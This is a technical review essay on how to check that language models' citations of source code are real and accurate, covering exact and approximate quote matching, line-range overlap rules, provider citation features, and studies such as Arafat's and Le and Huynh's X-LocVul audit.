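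The first version of the test, in *Code block evals*, required the two texts to match exactly. The later version removes the spaces at the start of every line from both texts before comparing them. According to a comment in the code, models sometimes remove indentation to make a snippet easier to read, which is usually desirable.

This is safe for Rust, the language of the file in the test, because Rust marks the beginning and end of a block with braces. Python uses indentation for the same purpose. Suppose a model quotes lines 16 to 18 of `session.py` like this:

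```
if record.expires_at < now():
    log.warning("session token has expired")
    return True
```

In the real file, `return True` is not inside the `if`, so it runs for every token that has a record. In the quotation, it runs only for expired ones. If the checker removes all leading spaces, the two texts become identical and the quotation passes. For Python, the checker should remove only the indentation that all the quoted lines share. A model can then shift a whole snippet to the left, but it can't move one line relative to the others.

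Zed's test also contains a programming mistake. To find where a block's code ends, it subtracts the length of the header from a position that was already correct. This cuts off the end of the code by the length of the header plus one character. If the test ran on a perfect copy of lines 16–17 under the header `auth/session.py#L16-17`, which has 22 characters, it would drop the last 23 characters and compare this with the file:

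```
if record.expires_at < now():
    log.warning("sess
```

The search succeeds because the fragment occurs in the file, and it would succeed even if the model had invented the missing part. But the final comparison rejects a correct citation because the fragment isn't equal to the two cited lines. Both versions of the test have this fault. A checking program therefore needs its own tests. Vaquill recommends running each check on citations known to be invented and quotations known to be garbled. Zed's case shows that the tests should also include correct citations.

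### Approximate matching

Some checkers go further and accept a quotation that is merely close to the source. A common measure of closeness is *edit distance*, the number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a similarity score:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

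For code, this score can be lower for a harmless change than for a serious one. Line 16 has 33 characters, including four spaces of indentation. If a model leaves out only the indentation when quoting it, the edit distance is 4 and the similarity is $1 - 4/33$, or about 88%. If the model instead changes only `<` to `>`, the distance is 1 and the similarity is about 97%. With a threshold of 90%, the program would reject the first quotation and accept the second, which reverses the comparison.

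Bakshi (2026), in *WorldBench*, uses a more careful rule. The benchmark asks models to write a program that draws an island with ten landscapes. A judge model then has to quote the lines that create each required feature, such as the cacti in the desert. The quotation counts only if a program can match it to the source under three rules:

- Differences in spacing don't matter.
- The program compares the quotation line by line and must find at least 80% of its lines.
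- A line with a garbled ending still counts if its first 85% is verbatim.

The rules stopped the judge from giving credit for lines that were not in the file. Before Bakshi introduced them, the judge gave credit for a plausible but nonexistent line that adds palm trees.

The 80% rule allows one wrong line in a quotation of five to nine lines, two in a quotation of ten to fourteen, and so on. One line is enough to change what a function does. Here are lines 14 to 18 of `session.py` with a single character altered:

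```
if record is None:
    return False
if record.expires_at > now():
    log.warning("session token has expired")
return True
```

Four of the five lines are in the file, which is exactly 80%, so the quotation passes with its comparison reversed.

The rule can also admit a safeguard that doesn't exist. Suppose the model quotes the whole function but adds the line that the programmer forgot:

```
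def is_valid(token):
    record = sessions.get(token)
    if record is None:
        return False
    if record.expires_at < now():
        log.warning("session token has expired")
        return False
    return True
```

This code rejects expired tokens, so it appears to prove the false claim. Seven of the eight lines are in their proper places, for a score of 87.5%. If the program looks for each line anywhere in the file, the score rises to 100%, because line 15 is also `return False`.

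A quotation can just as easily leave out a safeguard. If the model quotes the function without lines 14 and 15, all five remaining lines are in the file. But the quoted function would crash on an unknown token, because it would try to read the expiry time of a record that doesn't exist. The 80% rule measures only how much of the quotation is in the source, so it doesn't detect the missing lines.

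The 85% rule has its own weak spot, at the end of a line. Take this line from another imaginary program:

```
return sessions.get(token).expires_at - now() > 0
```

The line has 44 characters without spaces, and the first 85% end just after `expires_at`, so a model could change `> 0` to `< 0`, which reverses the result, and the line would still count as verbatim.

These tolerances are more reasonable in WorldBench than in a checker for explanations. Bakshi mainly wants to know whether the code for a feature exists, and a changed operator in the cactus code seldom affects the answer. But an explanation of how a login works may depend entirely on one operator. A checker for explanations would do better to split both texts into the units the programming language recognises, such as names, numbers and operators, and require the same units in the same order. It would then ignore spacing within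 a line but detect any change to a `<` or a `not`. For Python, the units must include changes of indentation.

Approximate matching does less harm when a program uses it only to find a passage. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) asks models to copy passages from ordinary documents and uses approximate matching to find the original when a copy isn't exact. In the example, the program would match the quotation with `>` to line 16 and show the reader the real line, with `<`. It should still record that the texts differed, since the model may have based its explanation on the wrong operator.

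### Letting the program copy the code

When a model gives only a file and line numbers, it can't misquote the source, because the program fetches those lines and shows them to the reader verbatim.

When a quotation fails the check, WorldBench rebuilds it from line numbers. Judge models sometimes joined separate lines or shortened them with an ellipsis, and a strict check rejected these quotations of real code along with invented ones. In one case, the judge's evidence for the sun's orbit, the seasons and the moon all failed, and the score fell from 14 to 8. Bakshi kept the check strict and added a repair step, in which a model sees part of the file with numbered lines and chooses the numbers that belong in the quotation. A program then rebuilds the quotation from those lines. With this step, the score rose to 13.

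The repair step guarantees that the text is real, because the model can only select code, not write it. The selected lines may still be irrelevant, or differ from the ones the original citation was meant to identify. The same is true of systems such as Le and Huynh's, which replace a generated line with the most similar real one.

A system can also use selection from the start. *SafeLLM* (2026), which answers questions from written guidelines, includes instructions for both selection and copying. For selection, the model receives the guideline with numbered lines and must end its response with only numbers or ranges such as 12-18. For copying, it reproduces the relevant sentences word for word. The selection instructions also tell the model to include a line when in doubt, while the copying instructions ask for the smallest sufficient set, so a difference in how much the two methods find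 could come from these instructions rather than from the use of line numbers.

Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this idea in 2024 as "Deterministic Quoting". In the same year, researchers at MIT presented SymGen, which works with tables. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* explains that the model writes the name of a cell wherever it wants to use the cell's contents, and a program following fixed rules copies the contents in. In a report on a basketball game, for example, the model would write the name of the cell that contains the team's name. People checked the resulting texts about 20% faster than with standard methods. SymGen guarantees that the copied words match the table, but the model can still name the wrong cell, and a person checking the text may not notice.

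Another approach restricts the model while it writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called *tokens*, and a program that runs the model can forbid some of them. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026), a quotation must begin with a token from the source. After that, the model may only continue with the next token of the source or close the quotation, so the quotation is always an exact, continuous piece of the source. It may still match more than one place, because text like `return False` may occur many times. The method also requires control over the choice of tokens, which companies that offer models over the internet don't usually give their customers.

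The library citeformer applies the same kind of control to the citation markers. If a system has supplied six sources, the model can't produce a marker for a seventh. In a test described in citeformer's *Guarantees*, the user demanded citations to sources 7 and 8 when there were only six. The model always produced them without the restriction and never did with it. For code, each source could be a file or a single function. The restriction guarantees that a cited source exists, and citeformer uses a separate model to judge whether the source supports the claim.

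### Citation features from model providers

Anthropic offers selection as a built-in feature. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the system divides each document into chunks. The model refers to chunks in an internal format, and the system converts these references into locations and copies the cited text. An earlier version of *Citations* guarantees that citations "contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The feature therefore ensures that the cited location exists in what the user sent, that the model received it, and that the copied text is exact.

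The standard chunks for plain text are sentences, which suit code badly. But a developer can also supply a list of blocks, which the system leaves as they are. If each block holds one line of `session.py`, the model can cite line ranges. The developer still has to convert the numbers, because Anthropic counts blocks from 0 and gives as the end the first block after the cited passage. If the first block sent is line $s$ of the file, then

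$$\text{first line} = \text{start index} + s, \qquad \text{last line} = \text{end index} + s - 1.$$

If the developer sends the whole file, $s = 1$, and lines 16–17 come back as start 15 and end 17. If the developer sends only the function, $s = 12$, and the same lines come back as start 4 and end 6. Page numbers in PDF files start from 1, but their ranges also exclude the end page.

The guarantee covers the documents in the request, not the repository. If the developer sends an old copy of `session.py`, the citation will be a valid pointer to old code, so the developer's program has to record the path and commit each document came from. The feature also doesn't guarantee a citation for every statement. Anthropic warns that a response may contain few or no citations if the instructions require JSON-only output, and advises developers who extract data to check that each field has at least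 one.

OpenAI's file search gives less precise citations. According to OpenAI's technical documentation, a file citation includes the file's identifier, its name and the position in the answer where the citation belongs, but no line, page or passage. OpenAI's guide shows an answer with four citations, all to the same PDF. A program can use these citations to open the right file, but not to find the relevant passage. For code, the developer would have to ask the model for line numbers separately and check them like any others.

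When a program copies the cited lines itself, the copy always matches the source, so comparing the two can't reveal a wrong citation. If a model miscounts and selects lines 5–6 of `session.py`, the program will print those lines exactly, and there will be no quotation from the model to expose the mistake. A developer can avoid this by asking the model for both a location and a few words from it. The program then compares the words with the cited lines, records any difference, and shows the reader its own copy of the code.

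## How well does checking line ranges against retrieved code work?

A context check takes almost no compute and catches citations to code the model never saw. How much else it catches depends on the rule for comparing line ranges, and the usual rule is very lenient. The fullest published test on code is Arafat's, from December 2025. Its headline results of 92% "citation accuracy" and no false alarms are better than the paper's own data support.

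### How the system works

Arafat's system divides a Python project into *chunks*, usually one function or class each, and stores the path and the first and last line of every chunk. When someone asks a question, it ranks the chunks by words shared with the question, similarity in meaning, and imports between files. The highest-ranked chunks go into the prompt, up to about 12,000 characters. The prompt requires the model to cite at least one place in the form `[file:start-end]` and to cite only the supplied code.

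After the model has answered, a program extracts the citations and compares each one with the retrieved chunks. If it finds no valid citation, it appends the location of the highest-ranked chunk. The check takes 15 milliseconds on average, out of 16.5 seconds for the whole answer.

Arafat tested six open models with at most 13 billion parameters on 180 questions, which gave 1,080 responses. Some questions came from templates such as "Where is X implemented?", and others came from GitHub discussions that already contained file paths or line numbers. Both kinds of question suit answers that point to a clear location in the code. The paper reports 30 repositories, but its description of the experimental setup mentions only six.

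### The overlap rule

The program accepts a citation if it shares at least one line with a retrieved chunk. A cited range $[a,b]$ and a retrieved range $[c,d]$ in the same file overlap when

$$a \le d \quad\text{and}\quad c \le b.$$

One of Arafat's examples comes from Werkzeug, a library for handling web requests. The function that matches requests to rules occupies lines 492 to 664 of `routing/map.py`. A citation to lines 498–512 passes, because $498 \le 664$ and $492 \le 512$. But a citation to lines 1–492 would pass too, because $1 \le 664$ and $492 \le 492$. That citation shares only line 492 with the function, so the retrieved code would include 0.2% of the cited lines.

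The rule doesn't replace a location check either. A citation to lines 600–5000 overlaps the chunk even if the file ends before line 5000. The reversed range 650–500 also satisfies both inequalities.

The obvious stricter rule is *full containment*, which requires $c \le a$ and $b \le d$. A less rigid one sets a minimum for the share of cited lines that the model saw:

$$\text{share seen} = \frac{\min(b,d) - \max(a,c) + 1}{b - a + 1},$$

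or zero if the ranges don't overlap. A third measure is *intersection over union*, the number of lines in both ranges divided by the number in either. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* (2025) uses it to compare the lines a model reports as faulty with the lines known to be faulty. Here is how the rules treat some possible citations when the system has retrieved lines 492–664:

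| Cited lines | Overlap | Share seen | Full containment | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 498–512 | accept | 100% | accept | 8.7% |
| 548–562 | accept | 100% | accept | 8.7% |
| 492–664 | accept | 100% | accept | 100% |
| 480–512 | accept | 63.6% | reject | 11.4% |
| 1–492 | accept | 0.2% | reject | 0.2% |
| 600–5000 | accept | 1.5% | reject | 1.4% |
| 470–491 | reject | 0% | reject | 0% |

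Intersection over union is a poor way to check citations against retrieved code, because a precise 15-line citation gets a low score while a citation to the entire function gets a perfect one. It makes sense only when someone has marked the exact lines a citation should name.

Requiring full containment would stop the worst cases, but it can raise false alarms at the edges of chunks. Suppose the system retrieves `is_valid` (lines 12–18 of `auth/session.py`) and the next function (lines 21–30) as separate chunks. A citation to lines 12–30 fits in neither chunk, although the model was given every cited line except two blank ones. A program can avoid this false alarm by pooling a file's retrieved lines before comparing them with the citation, and by ignoring blank lines.

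A checker can also record how fully a citation matches its source. *GRACE* (2026), which builds a set of questions about Canadian law, does this for quotations. Its model often joined separate excerpts from one provision, and a plain search for the joined text would have marked these valid quotations as invented. *GRACE* therefore sorts quotations into six tiers, including one for quotations whose pieces all occur word for word in the act. It drops a question only if a quotation falls into the bottom two tiers. A checker for code could similarly record whether all, some or none of the cited lines were in the retrieved code.

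These rules do little to catch a model's miscounting within a long chunk. A model that meant to cite lines 498–512 but counted 50 lines too far would cite lines 548–562, as in the table, and even the full containment rule accepts that citation. The overlap rule would accept it even if the model had counted up to 166 lines too far. Arafat found that some flagged citations were 10 to 50 lines off, but the check can flag such an error only when it moves the citation out of the chunk.

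Nor does containment discourage citations that are too long. A model that cites all 173 lines of the function will pass every time, and the reader still has to find the 15 that matter. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), which scores citations in long documents, multiplies the precision of a quoted passage by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{length of the correct passage}}{\text{length of the cited passage}}\right).$$

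Measured in lines, that would be 15/173, or 8.7%. This penalty requires the correct passage, which a benchmark has but a program checking live answers doesn't, so the program can at best limit the length of a citation.

Scores can change a lot depending on whether the check compares file names or the code inside the files. Li and colleagues scored the citations of security agents from 0 to 1, combining the share of an agent's citations that were right with the share of the right code that it cited. When they compared only file names, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost level, at 0.687 and 0.679. When they compared the code inside the files, the scores fell to 0.372 and 0.199.

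### Context checks for agents

Arafat's system picks the code before the model starts writing, so the program has a record of what the model received. An agent chooses what to open as it works, so the program needs a log of what the agent received. *STAMP* (2026) keeps one for agents that search the web. It converts web addresses to a standard form, records the step at which each document first became available, and discards citations that match no document from the run. A document counts as available even if it only appeared in a list of search results. A model judge then decides whether the remaining cited documents support the particular fact.

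For code, the log should record which lines the agent saw, as well as which files. For example, a text search for "expires" shows an agent only line 16 of `session.py`. If the log records only the file name, the program will accept a citation to any line in that file.

The check also gets weaker as the agent reads more. In Arafat's experiment, the model saw only a small part of the project, so a made-up location was unlikely to fall inside a retrieved chunk. An agent may open dozens of files before it answers. Once it has opened the whole project, the context check accepts every citation that a location check accepts.

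Arafat's program compares citations with the line ranges stored in an index when the system last processed the project, so a citation passes even if its lines have since moved. Arafat's remedy is to compare commits and reprocess the changed files.

### Most failures were not wrong locations

Arafat sorted the responses that didn't cite code as instructed into four types:

| Failure | Share | Example |
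|---|---|---|
| No citation | 48% | a description of the right method, without a location |
| Malformed citation | 28% | "See map.py lines 492-664" |
| Invented location | 16% | `routing/validator.py:123-145`, a file that doesn't exist |
| Outside the context | 8% | a real file, but lines that the model didn't receive |

Missing or badly written citations made up 76% of the failures, and the other 24% pointed to a place that didn't exist or that the model hadn't seen. A more tolerant parser would recover some of the badly written ones, since "map.py lines 492-664" identifies the exact function.

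The paper's search pattern is probably too strict. It requires two line numbers, so it doesn't match citations to a single line. Arafat presents one answer as a model of completeness because it cites `pool.py:234`, `exceptions.py:89` and `config.py:45`, but the program would extract none of these citations.

### What the 92% counts

Arafat defines citation accuracy as the share of responses with *at least one* valid citation, so a response with one valid citation and four invented ones counts as accurate. This matters when answers contain several citations. In a smaller study of 30 questions about Werkzeug and the web framework Flask, the average was 5.2 per answer. If each of five citations had only a 40% chance of being valid, independently of the others, then

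$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 0.92$$

of the answers would still have at least one. The true rate was surely higher (in the smaller study, all 156 citations passed), but the 92% can't show how much higher.

The figure also includes citations that the system, rather than the model, appended. Of the responses with a valid citation, 32% had only an appended one. Appended citations always pass because the program copies them from the list of chunks it checks against. If the other 68% contained the model's own citation, models cited valid code in about 63% of all responses.

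When a system appends a citation, it adds a search result to a sentence the model has already written, perhaps on the basis of other code. Arafat reports that the top-ranked chunk was relevant 87% of the time, so roughly one appended citation in eight would lead the reader to irrelevant code. The share may be higher in practice if models tend to leave out citations when the retrieved code doesn't help them. A system that appends locations should label them as its own and count them separately. *GRACE* takes a similar precaution by checking the citations of the model that writes the questions separately from those of the model that answers them. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin also avoided this kind of circular check in their survey of research software. They tested 538 of their classifications against facts copied from the repositories or papers, and never counted an evidence card as evidence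 for itself.

It isn't clear why the result is 92%. If the system appends a location whenever it finds no valid citation, every response should have one, and the figure should be 100%. Arafat attributes the missing 8% to malformed or out-of-context citations in one place, and to the system retrieving the wrong code in another. The second explanation fits the drop in accuracy when the system used only one of its two search methods, to 78% with one and 74% with the other. A citation can overlap irrelevant chunks as easily as relevant ones, so a pure overlap measure shouldn't depend much on the quality of the search. The 92% seems to reflect both whether the citation matched the retrieved code and whether the system had retrieved the right code.

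The rates for single models don't match the totals either:

| Model | Responses with the model's own citation | Responses counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 88% | 2% |
| Llama 3 Groq 8B | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | 79% | 7% |
| Code Llama 13B | 74% | 12% |
| Phi-3-mini | 68% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 19% |
| Average | 75.5% | 10% |

Every model answered the same 180 questions, so the averages should equal the overall rates. The text gives 68% and 8% instead. It also states that coverage would fall as low as 22% for some models without appended citations, but the lowest rate in the table is 62%.

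Arafat concludes that models which cite more reliably also hallucinate less, and reports a correlation of −0.72. The six pairs in the table give a correlation of −0.995. Both are negative, but six models is a small sample, and an invented citation probably worsens a model's score in both columns.

### False alarms and misses

According to the paper, the check raised no false alarms in 1,080 responses. But in the paper's manual review of 324 of those responses, 31 of 32 flags were correct. The other was a false alarm, raised because the citation narrowly missed a retrieved chunk due to where the system had divided the file. One false alarm in 32 is a good result, though with so few flags the true share could be as high as about 16%. The 32 flags make up 9.9% of the sample, which is closer to the table's average of 10% than to the 8% in the text.

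Arafat reports no misses among the responses that passed. But the reviewers confirmed only that each cited location was in the context, which is what the program tests, so their result shows only that the program compares ranges correctly. Nobody seems to have measured how many citations accepted by an overlap check support their claims.

One of the accepted citations appears to be wrong. Arafat prints an answer about how Werkzeug handles restrictions on request methods such as GET and POST. The answer mentions the error `MethodNotAllowed` and cites `werkzeug/exceptions.py:67-82`. The citation passed because the system had retrieved lines 67–89 of that file, but elsewhere in the same example the paper places `MethodNotAllowed` at lines 345–378.

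The second location, lines 345–378, is probably the right one. Flask Unchained's *Source code for werkzeug.exceptions* reproduces the file from an earlier release, where lines 67–82 belong to `HTTPException`, the general class on which the specific errors build. `MethodNotAllowed` starts at about line 413 in that release and is 34 lines long, exactly the length of the range 345–378. Most of the difference in position comes from a method of about 60 lines that was due to be removed before the release Arafat used. If the paper reports its example accurately, the check accepted a citation to the wrong class, and full containment would have accepted it too. Searching the cited lines for `MethodNotAllowed` would have exposed the mistake.

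### How far the results carry over

These rates are out of date, since all six models come from 2023 or 2024. Arafat also ran compressed versions that fit on an ordinary computer. Today's models probably omit or garble far fewer citations, especially when a system asks for the path and line numbers in separate fields. Results for newer agents show that choosing the wrong lines is a more persistent problem.

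Arafat's comparisons don't isolate the effect of the check. A November 2023 version of ChatGPT gave invented or misplaced citations in 14 of 30 answers, but it had no access to the code, so the contrast mainly shows the value of access. Five developers averaged 6.8 minutes per question with their usual tools and 2.7 minutes with the system, but they had already tried the same questions with their own tools, so practice may explain some of the gain. A better experiment would give the same models the same code, with and without the check, and have people judge whether the cited lines support the claims.

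### What no rule about ranges can catch

A stricter rule can reject more citations, but it can't detect a missing one. Arafat's questions included 112 that needed more than one file. In 45 of them, the main code relied on a helper function defined elsewhere; in 34, on an error defined elsewhere; and in 33, on configuration. In each case, an answer that cited only the main file would pass.

The system reduces this problem by following imports to retrieve related files for the model, which raised the share of these questions with complete citations from 58% to 82%. Spreading the limited space in the prompt over several files also helped. With this approach, 17 of 20 answers were complete, whereas 9 of 20 discussed only the main code when the system took the highest-ranked chunks. The program could also use its record of imports to warn the reader when an answer names an error from another file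 without citing that file, but Arafat uses the record only for retrieval.

Newer agents leave out the same kind of evidence. Li and colleagues found that, when the agents also had to label each citation's role correctly, the share of flaw-introducing code they cited was more than three times the share of supporting declarations they cited.

Arafat concedes that the check can't tell whether a model has misunderstood the code it cites. For example, a model might falsely claim that `is_valid` rejects expired tokens and cite lines 16–17 of `session.py`. If the system retrieved lines 12–18, the citation passes both the overlap rule and full containment.

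## Does citing a real line make an explanation more accurate?

Citing a real line probably doesn't make an explanation more accurate by itself. Models fix more bugs when someone shows them the correct line, but a real line can still be useless or misleading. The most direct test on explanations comes from X-LocVul, the system for finding security flaws in C and C++ functions that Le and Huynh audited in September 2026. When its explaining model received a suspect line, human raters found the explanations better supported but no more accurate. That model was very small, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with a stronger one.

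### The three stages of X-LocVul

X-LocVul passes each function through three models in turn:

1. **Detection.** UniXCoder, a small model trained on code, estimates the probability that the function contains a flaw and guesses the type of weakness. If the probability is below a threshold, the process stops here.
2. **Localization.** CodeT5, another small model, writes out the statement it considers faulty. A program then replaces this text with the most similar real line of the function.
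3. **Explanation.** Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, receives the function, the line and sometimes the weakness type. It describes the flaw, the evidence, the root cause and a possible repair.

Each stage mostly receives only the previous stage's final choice. If two lines matched almost equally well, the explaining model receives the chosen line without any indication that the choice was close. Le and Huynh therefore separate three ways an explanation can fail. An earlier stage may pick the wrong line, the system may drop the information that the choice was doubtful, or the explaining model may misread the right line.

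The detector would be a serious problem in practice. At its chosen threshold, the version that also learned weakness types caught about 5% of the vulnerable functions, and none in newer code. The explaining model was tested on functions already known to be vulnerable, so the detector's misses don't affect those tests.

### Replacing a generated line with a real one

The replacement step comes from an earlier system, described in *LocVul* by Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues. They noticed that CodeT5 often wrote lines that were close to lines in the function but didn't match them exactly. In their example, the model writes `copyString(buffer, input);` where the source has `strcpy(buffer, input);`. Their program keeps a generated line if it exists in the function. Otherwise, it converts the generated line and every line in the function into lists of numbers that represent their meaning,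 then replaces the generated line with the function line whose numbers are closest.

Le and Huynh compared this with a simpler method based on spelling:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell_i \in f}\ \text{sim}_{\text{edit}}\big(N(\hat{g}),\, N(\ell_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the generated statement, $\ell_i$ is a line of the function $f$, and $N$ normalises the text. The program scores $\hat{g}$ against every line and returns the highest-scoring line, $\ell^*$. The paper doesn't define the score, but the usual choice is similarity based on edit distance.

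This works well for `copyString`, where the model seems to have meant the real line. It works badly when the generated text shows that the model has misunderstood the code. Suppose a model has to name the line of `is_valid` that deals with expired tokens, and it wrongly assumes that the function raises an error. It might write

```
raise Expired("session token has expired")
```

The most similar line in `auth/session.py` is line 17, `log.warning("session token has expired")`. Turning the model's text into this line takes 12 edits, and the longer of the two has 42 characters, so the similarity is $1 - 12/42$, or about 71%. The program would report line 17, which is real and concerns expiry, but only writes to a log, while the model's text described a rejection. The replacement hides this difference unless the program also saves the original text.

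### How often the replacement finds the right line

The paper reports how often each method ranked an annotated line first:

| Method | Right line first |
|---|---|
| Raw ranking of the generated statements | 83.06% |
| Exact matches only | 41.60% |
| Nearest line by spelling | 83.79% |
| Nearest line by meaning | 82.21% |

Replacement by spelling scored 1.59 percentage points higher than replacement by meaning (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 2.94). It scored only 0.73 points higher than the raw ranking, and the interval for that difference, −0.76 to 2.31, includes zero. Le and Huynh therefore don't claim that replacement improves localization.

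Two of these figures are hard to reconcile. In 90.83% of cases the generated statement matched no line of the source, which leaves 9.17% that could match exactly. Yet exact matching put the right line first in 41.60% of cases. The two figures might count different things, since the model can produce several statements for one function. CodeT5 kept four candidate outputs during generation. If each contained one statement, at most $4 \times 9.17\% \approx 36.7\%$ of functions could have had an exact match, which is still below 41.60%.

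The raw ranking's 83% accuracy is even more puzzling. If nine in ten statements weren't in the source, it could hardly have found the right line that often unless some lenient matching took place before the scoring. In that case both methods would include a form of replacement, and we could learn little about replacement by comparing them. The paper also gives a "rescue rate", the share of cases that replacement recovered, of 6.51%, which matches neither the 42-point gap between spelling and exact matching nor the 0.73-point gap between spelling and the raw ranking.

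Le and Huynh acknowledge that they no longer have the individual rankings, the replacement code or the exact method behind the raw figure. Nobody can recompute the table, so even the 83.79% needs some caution.

### What people thought of the explanations

The study of explanations is better documented because Le and Huynh published the individual scores. They chose 50 vulnerable functions, five from each of ten families of weakness, and had the model explain each one under four conditions. Two raters scored all 200 explanations without seeing which condition had produced them. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on root cause, support from evidence, weakness type and suggested repair, and marked whether it contained an unsupported claim.

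| What the model received | Root cause | Evidence support | Weakness type | Repair | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 1.40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function and predicted line | 1.34 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function, predicted line and predicted type | 1.40 | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 86% |
| Function, correct line and correct type | 1.86 | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.59 | 87% |

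Supplying a predicted line raised the score for evidence support by more than a point but didn't change the scores for root cause and repair. Adding the predicted weakness type didn't help either, perhaps because the detector predicted it so poorly. Even with the correct line and type, 87% of the explanations made a claim that the raters found unsupported.

Le and Huynh ran 15 comparisons and corrected for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Three remained significant. The predicted line improved the evidence support score over the function alone, and the correct line and type improved the scores for both evidence support and weakness type over the predicted line. The correct line and type also raised the root-cause score by 0.52 points, but the p-value for this difference rose from about 0.02 to 0.25 after the correction. The difference may be real, but the study is too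 small to show it.

The measures that improved are the ones a model can improve by repeating what is in the prompt. It can copy a line from the prompt into the explanation as evidence, and it can repeat the correct weakness type if the prompt contains it. Finding the root cause or a repair requires understanding the code, and the scores for both stayed below 2 out of 5 in every condition.

An older test run, outside the study, produced an explanation that was partly correct but still misleading. The system analysed a flaw in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, and selected the line `if (ndo->ndo_vflag > 1) {`. The explanation correctly described a missing bounds check but called the flaw a "buffer overflow". The flaw actually lets the program read past the end of its data, which is a different weakness.

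The study can't show what a correct line achieves alone, because no condition supplied the correct line without the correct type. Le and Huynh also don't separate the cases where the predicted line was right from those where it was wrong, so the flat root-cause score could mean that the model made no use of correct lines, or that correct lines helped about as much as wrong ones hurt.

Le and Huynh's study has other weaknesses. It included only functions for which the system produced output in all four conditions, which may have removed difficult cases. The model wrote one explanation per condition, at a setting that makes its output vary from run to run. The raters could often guess the condition from the text. The final prompt and the raters' original instructions are lost, so nobody can repeat the study exactly or know precisely what counted as an unsupported claim.

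### Would a stronger model do better?

Current models explain code with far fewer errors. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to describe C and C++ functions from seven angles, such as memory access and control flow, without saying whether the function was vulnerable. Two reviewers checked 210 of these descriptions and rated 97.6% and 99.5% fully correct. An older open model with 32 billion parameters got 58% and 66%. *X-LocVul*'s rate of 90% unsupported claims is therefore weak evidence about leading models.

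Explanations that do give a verdict also score well. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), people rated explanations of security flaws out of 2, giving Claude Haiku 4.5 an average of 1.94 and GPT-5 Mini 1.85. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the case of a supplied line, because its system explains warnings from Semgrep, an ordinary program that searches code for risky patterns and reports their locations. Four security trainers considered 90% of the explanations accurate. But neither study compared explanations with and without a location, so the high scores don't show that locations help.

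Accurate statements about the code don't guarantee the right conclusion either. Trad and colleagues give the example of a function from QEMU, a program that simulates computers. The function reads from an array at a position it never checks. GPT-5.4 correctly identified that no visible check limited the position, but when it had to give a verdict from the code alone, it classified the function as not vulnerable.

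Giving GPT-5.4 its own descriptions didn't make its classifications more accurate. On 526 functions, it classified 68.3% correctly from the code alone and 65.4% when it also received the descriptions. The same descriptions raised the accuracy of a separately trained classifier from 67.9% to 75.5%, so they contained useful information that GPT-5.4 apparently didn't use.

### Correct and incorrect locations in bug fixing

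The best evidence on stronger models comes from experiments in which they had to repair code instead of explaining it. A repair is easier to score, since a program can run the tests. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) gave three models a vulnerable function and a description of the flaw, and varied only the line that the prompt pointed to. The table shows how many of 230 flaws each model repaired:

| Line supplied | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
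|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 52 | 44 | 46.3 |
| Exact lines of the official fix | 50 | 62 | 51 | 54.3 |
| Random line within five lines of the flaw | 41 | 51 | 49 | 47.0 |
| Random line more than five lines away | 36 | 49 | 43 | 42.7 |

The exact lines increased the number of repairs by about 17%, a near miss gave almost no benefit on average, and a line further away reduced repairs by about 8%. The increase and the reduction appeared in all three models, though each model made only one attempt per flaw and some of the differences are tiny. Every line in this experiment was real, so a location check would have accepted them all.

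Knowing the exact lines may help a model less with explaining a bug than with repairing it. The location of the change is part of the answer to a repair task. An explanation also has to include why the code is wrong, and knowing the line helps less with that.

A confident but wrong diagnosis seems to do more damage. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 538 faulty Python programs. Each program came with a correct instruction, no instruction, or an instruction that blamed the wrong place in the code. All five models did clearly worse with the wrong instruction than with the correct one, and the three open models did worse with it than with no instruction. When the same models only had to judge whether the wrong instruction identified the cause, they usually recognized that it didn't. A system like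 X-LocVul has no such check, because its last stage only receives a line and explains it.

For explanations there is only a correlation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelDiag*, built a system that finds the function responsible for a crash in Linux and then explains the crash on that basis. GPT-5.2 compared the explanations for 279 crashes with the official fixes and gave scores out of 5:

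| Function chosen by the system | Crashes | Agreement with the real cause | Usefulness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93 | 3.65 | 3.73 | 4.28 |
| Wrong | 186 | 2.48 | 2.54 | 4.18 |

Explanations based on the correct function were much better, but this doesn't prove that the location made them better, because some crashes are easier both to locate and to explain. GPT-5.2 also had the correct function when it graded the explanations, so it could mark one down just for naming a different function. Even an explanation that names the correct function can cite the wrong line within it.

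### Why readers may trust a real but useless line

Clarity scores in *KernelDiag* were almost the same whether or not the system had found the right function. The small difference was not statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues found the same for two competing systems. A model can write a coherent explanation that points to the wrong code, so readers can't judge the location by the quality of the writing.

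The number of citations isn't a good guide either. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) studied three inexpensive models' explanations of 12 bugs. One of their six tests automatically checked for at least two references to lines or functions. Giving the models only extracts of the code with line numbers improved the explanations mainly on this test. But correctly identifying the problem or giving a clear chain of causes was a better sign than passing this test that an explanation would help a model fix the bug.

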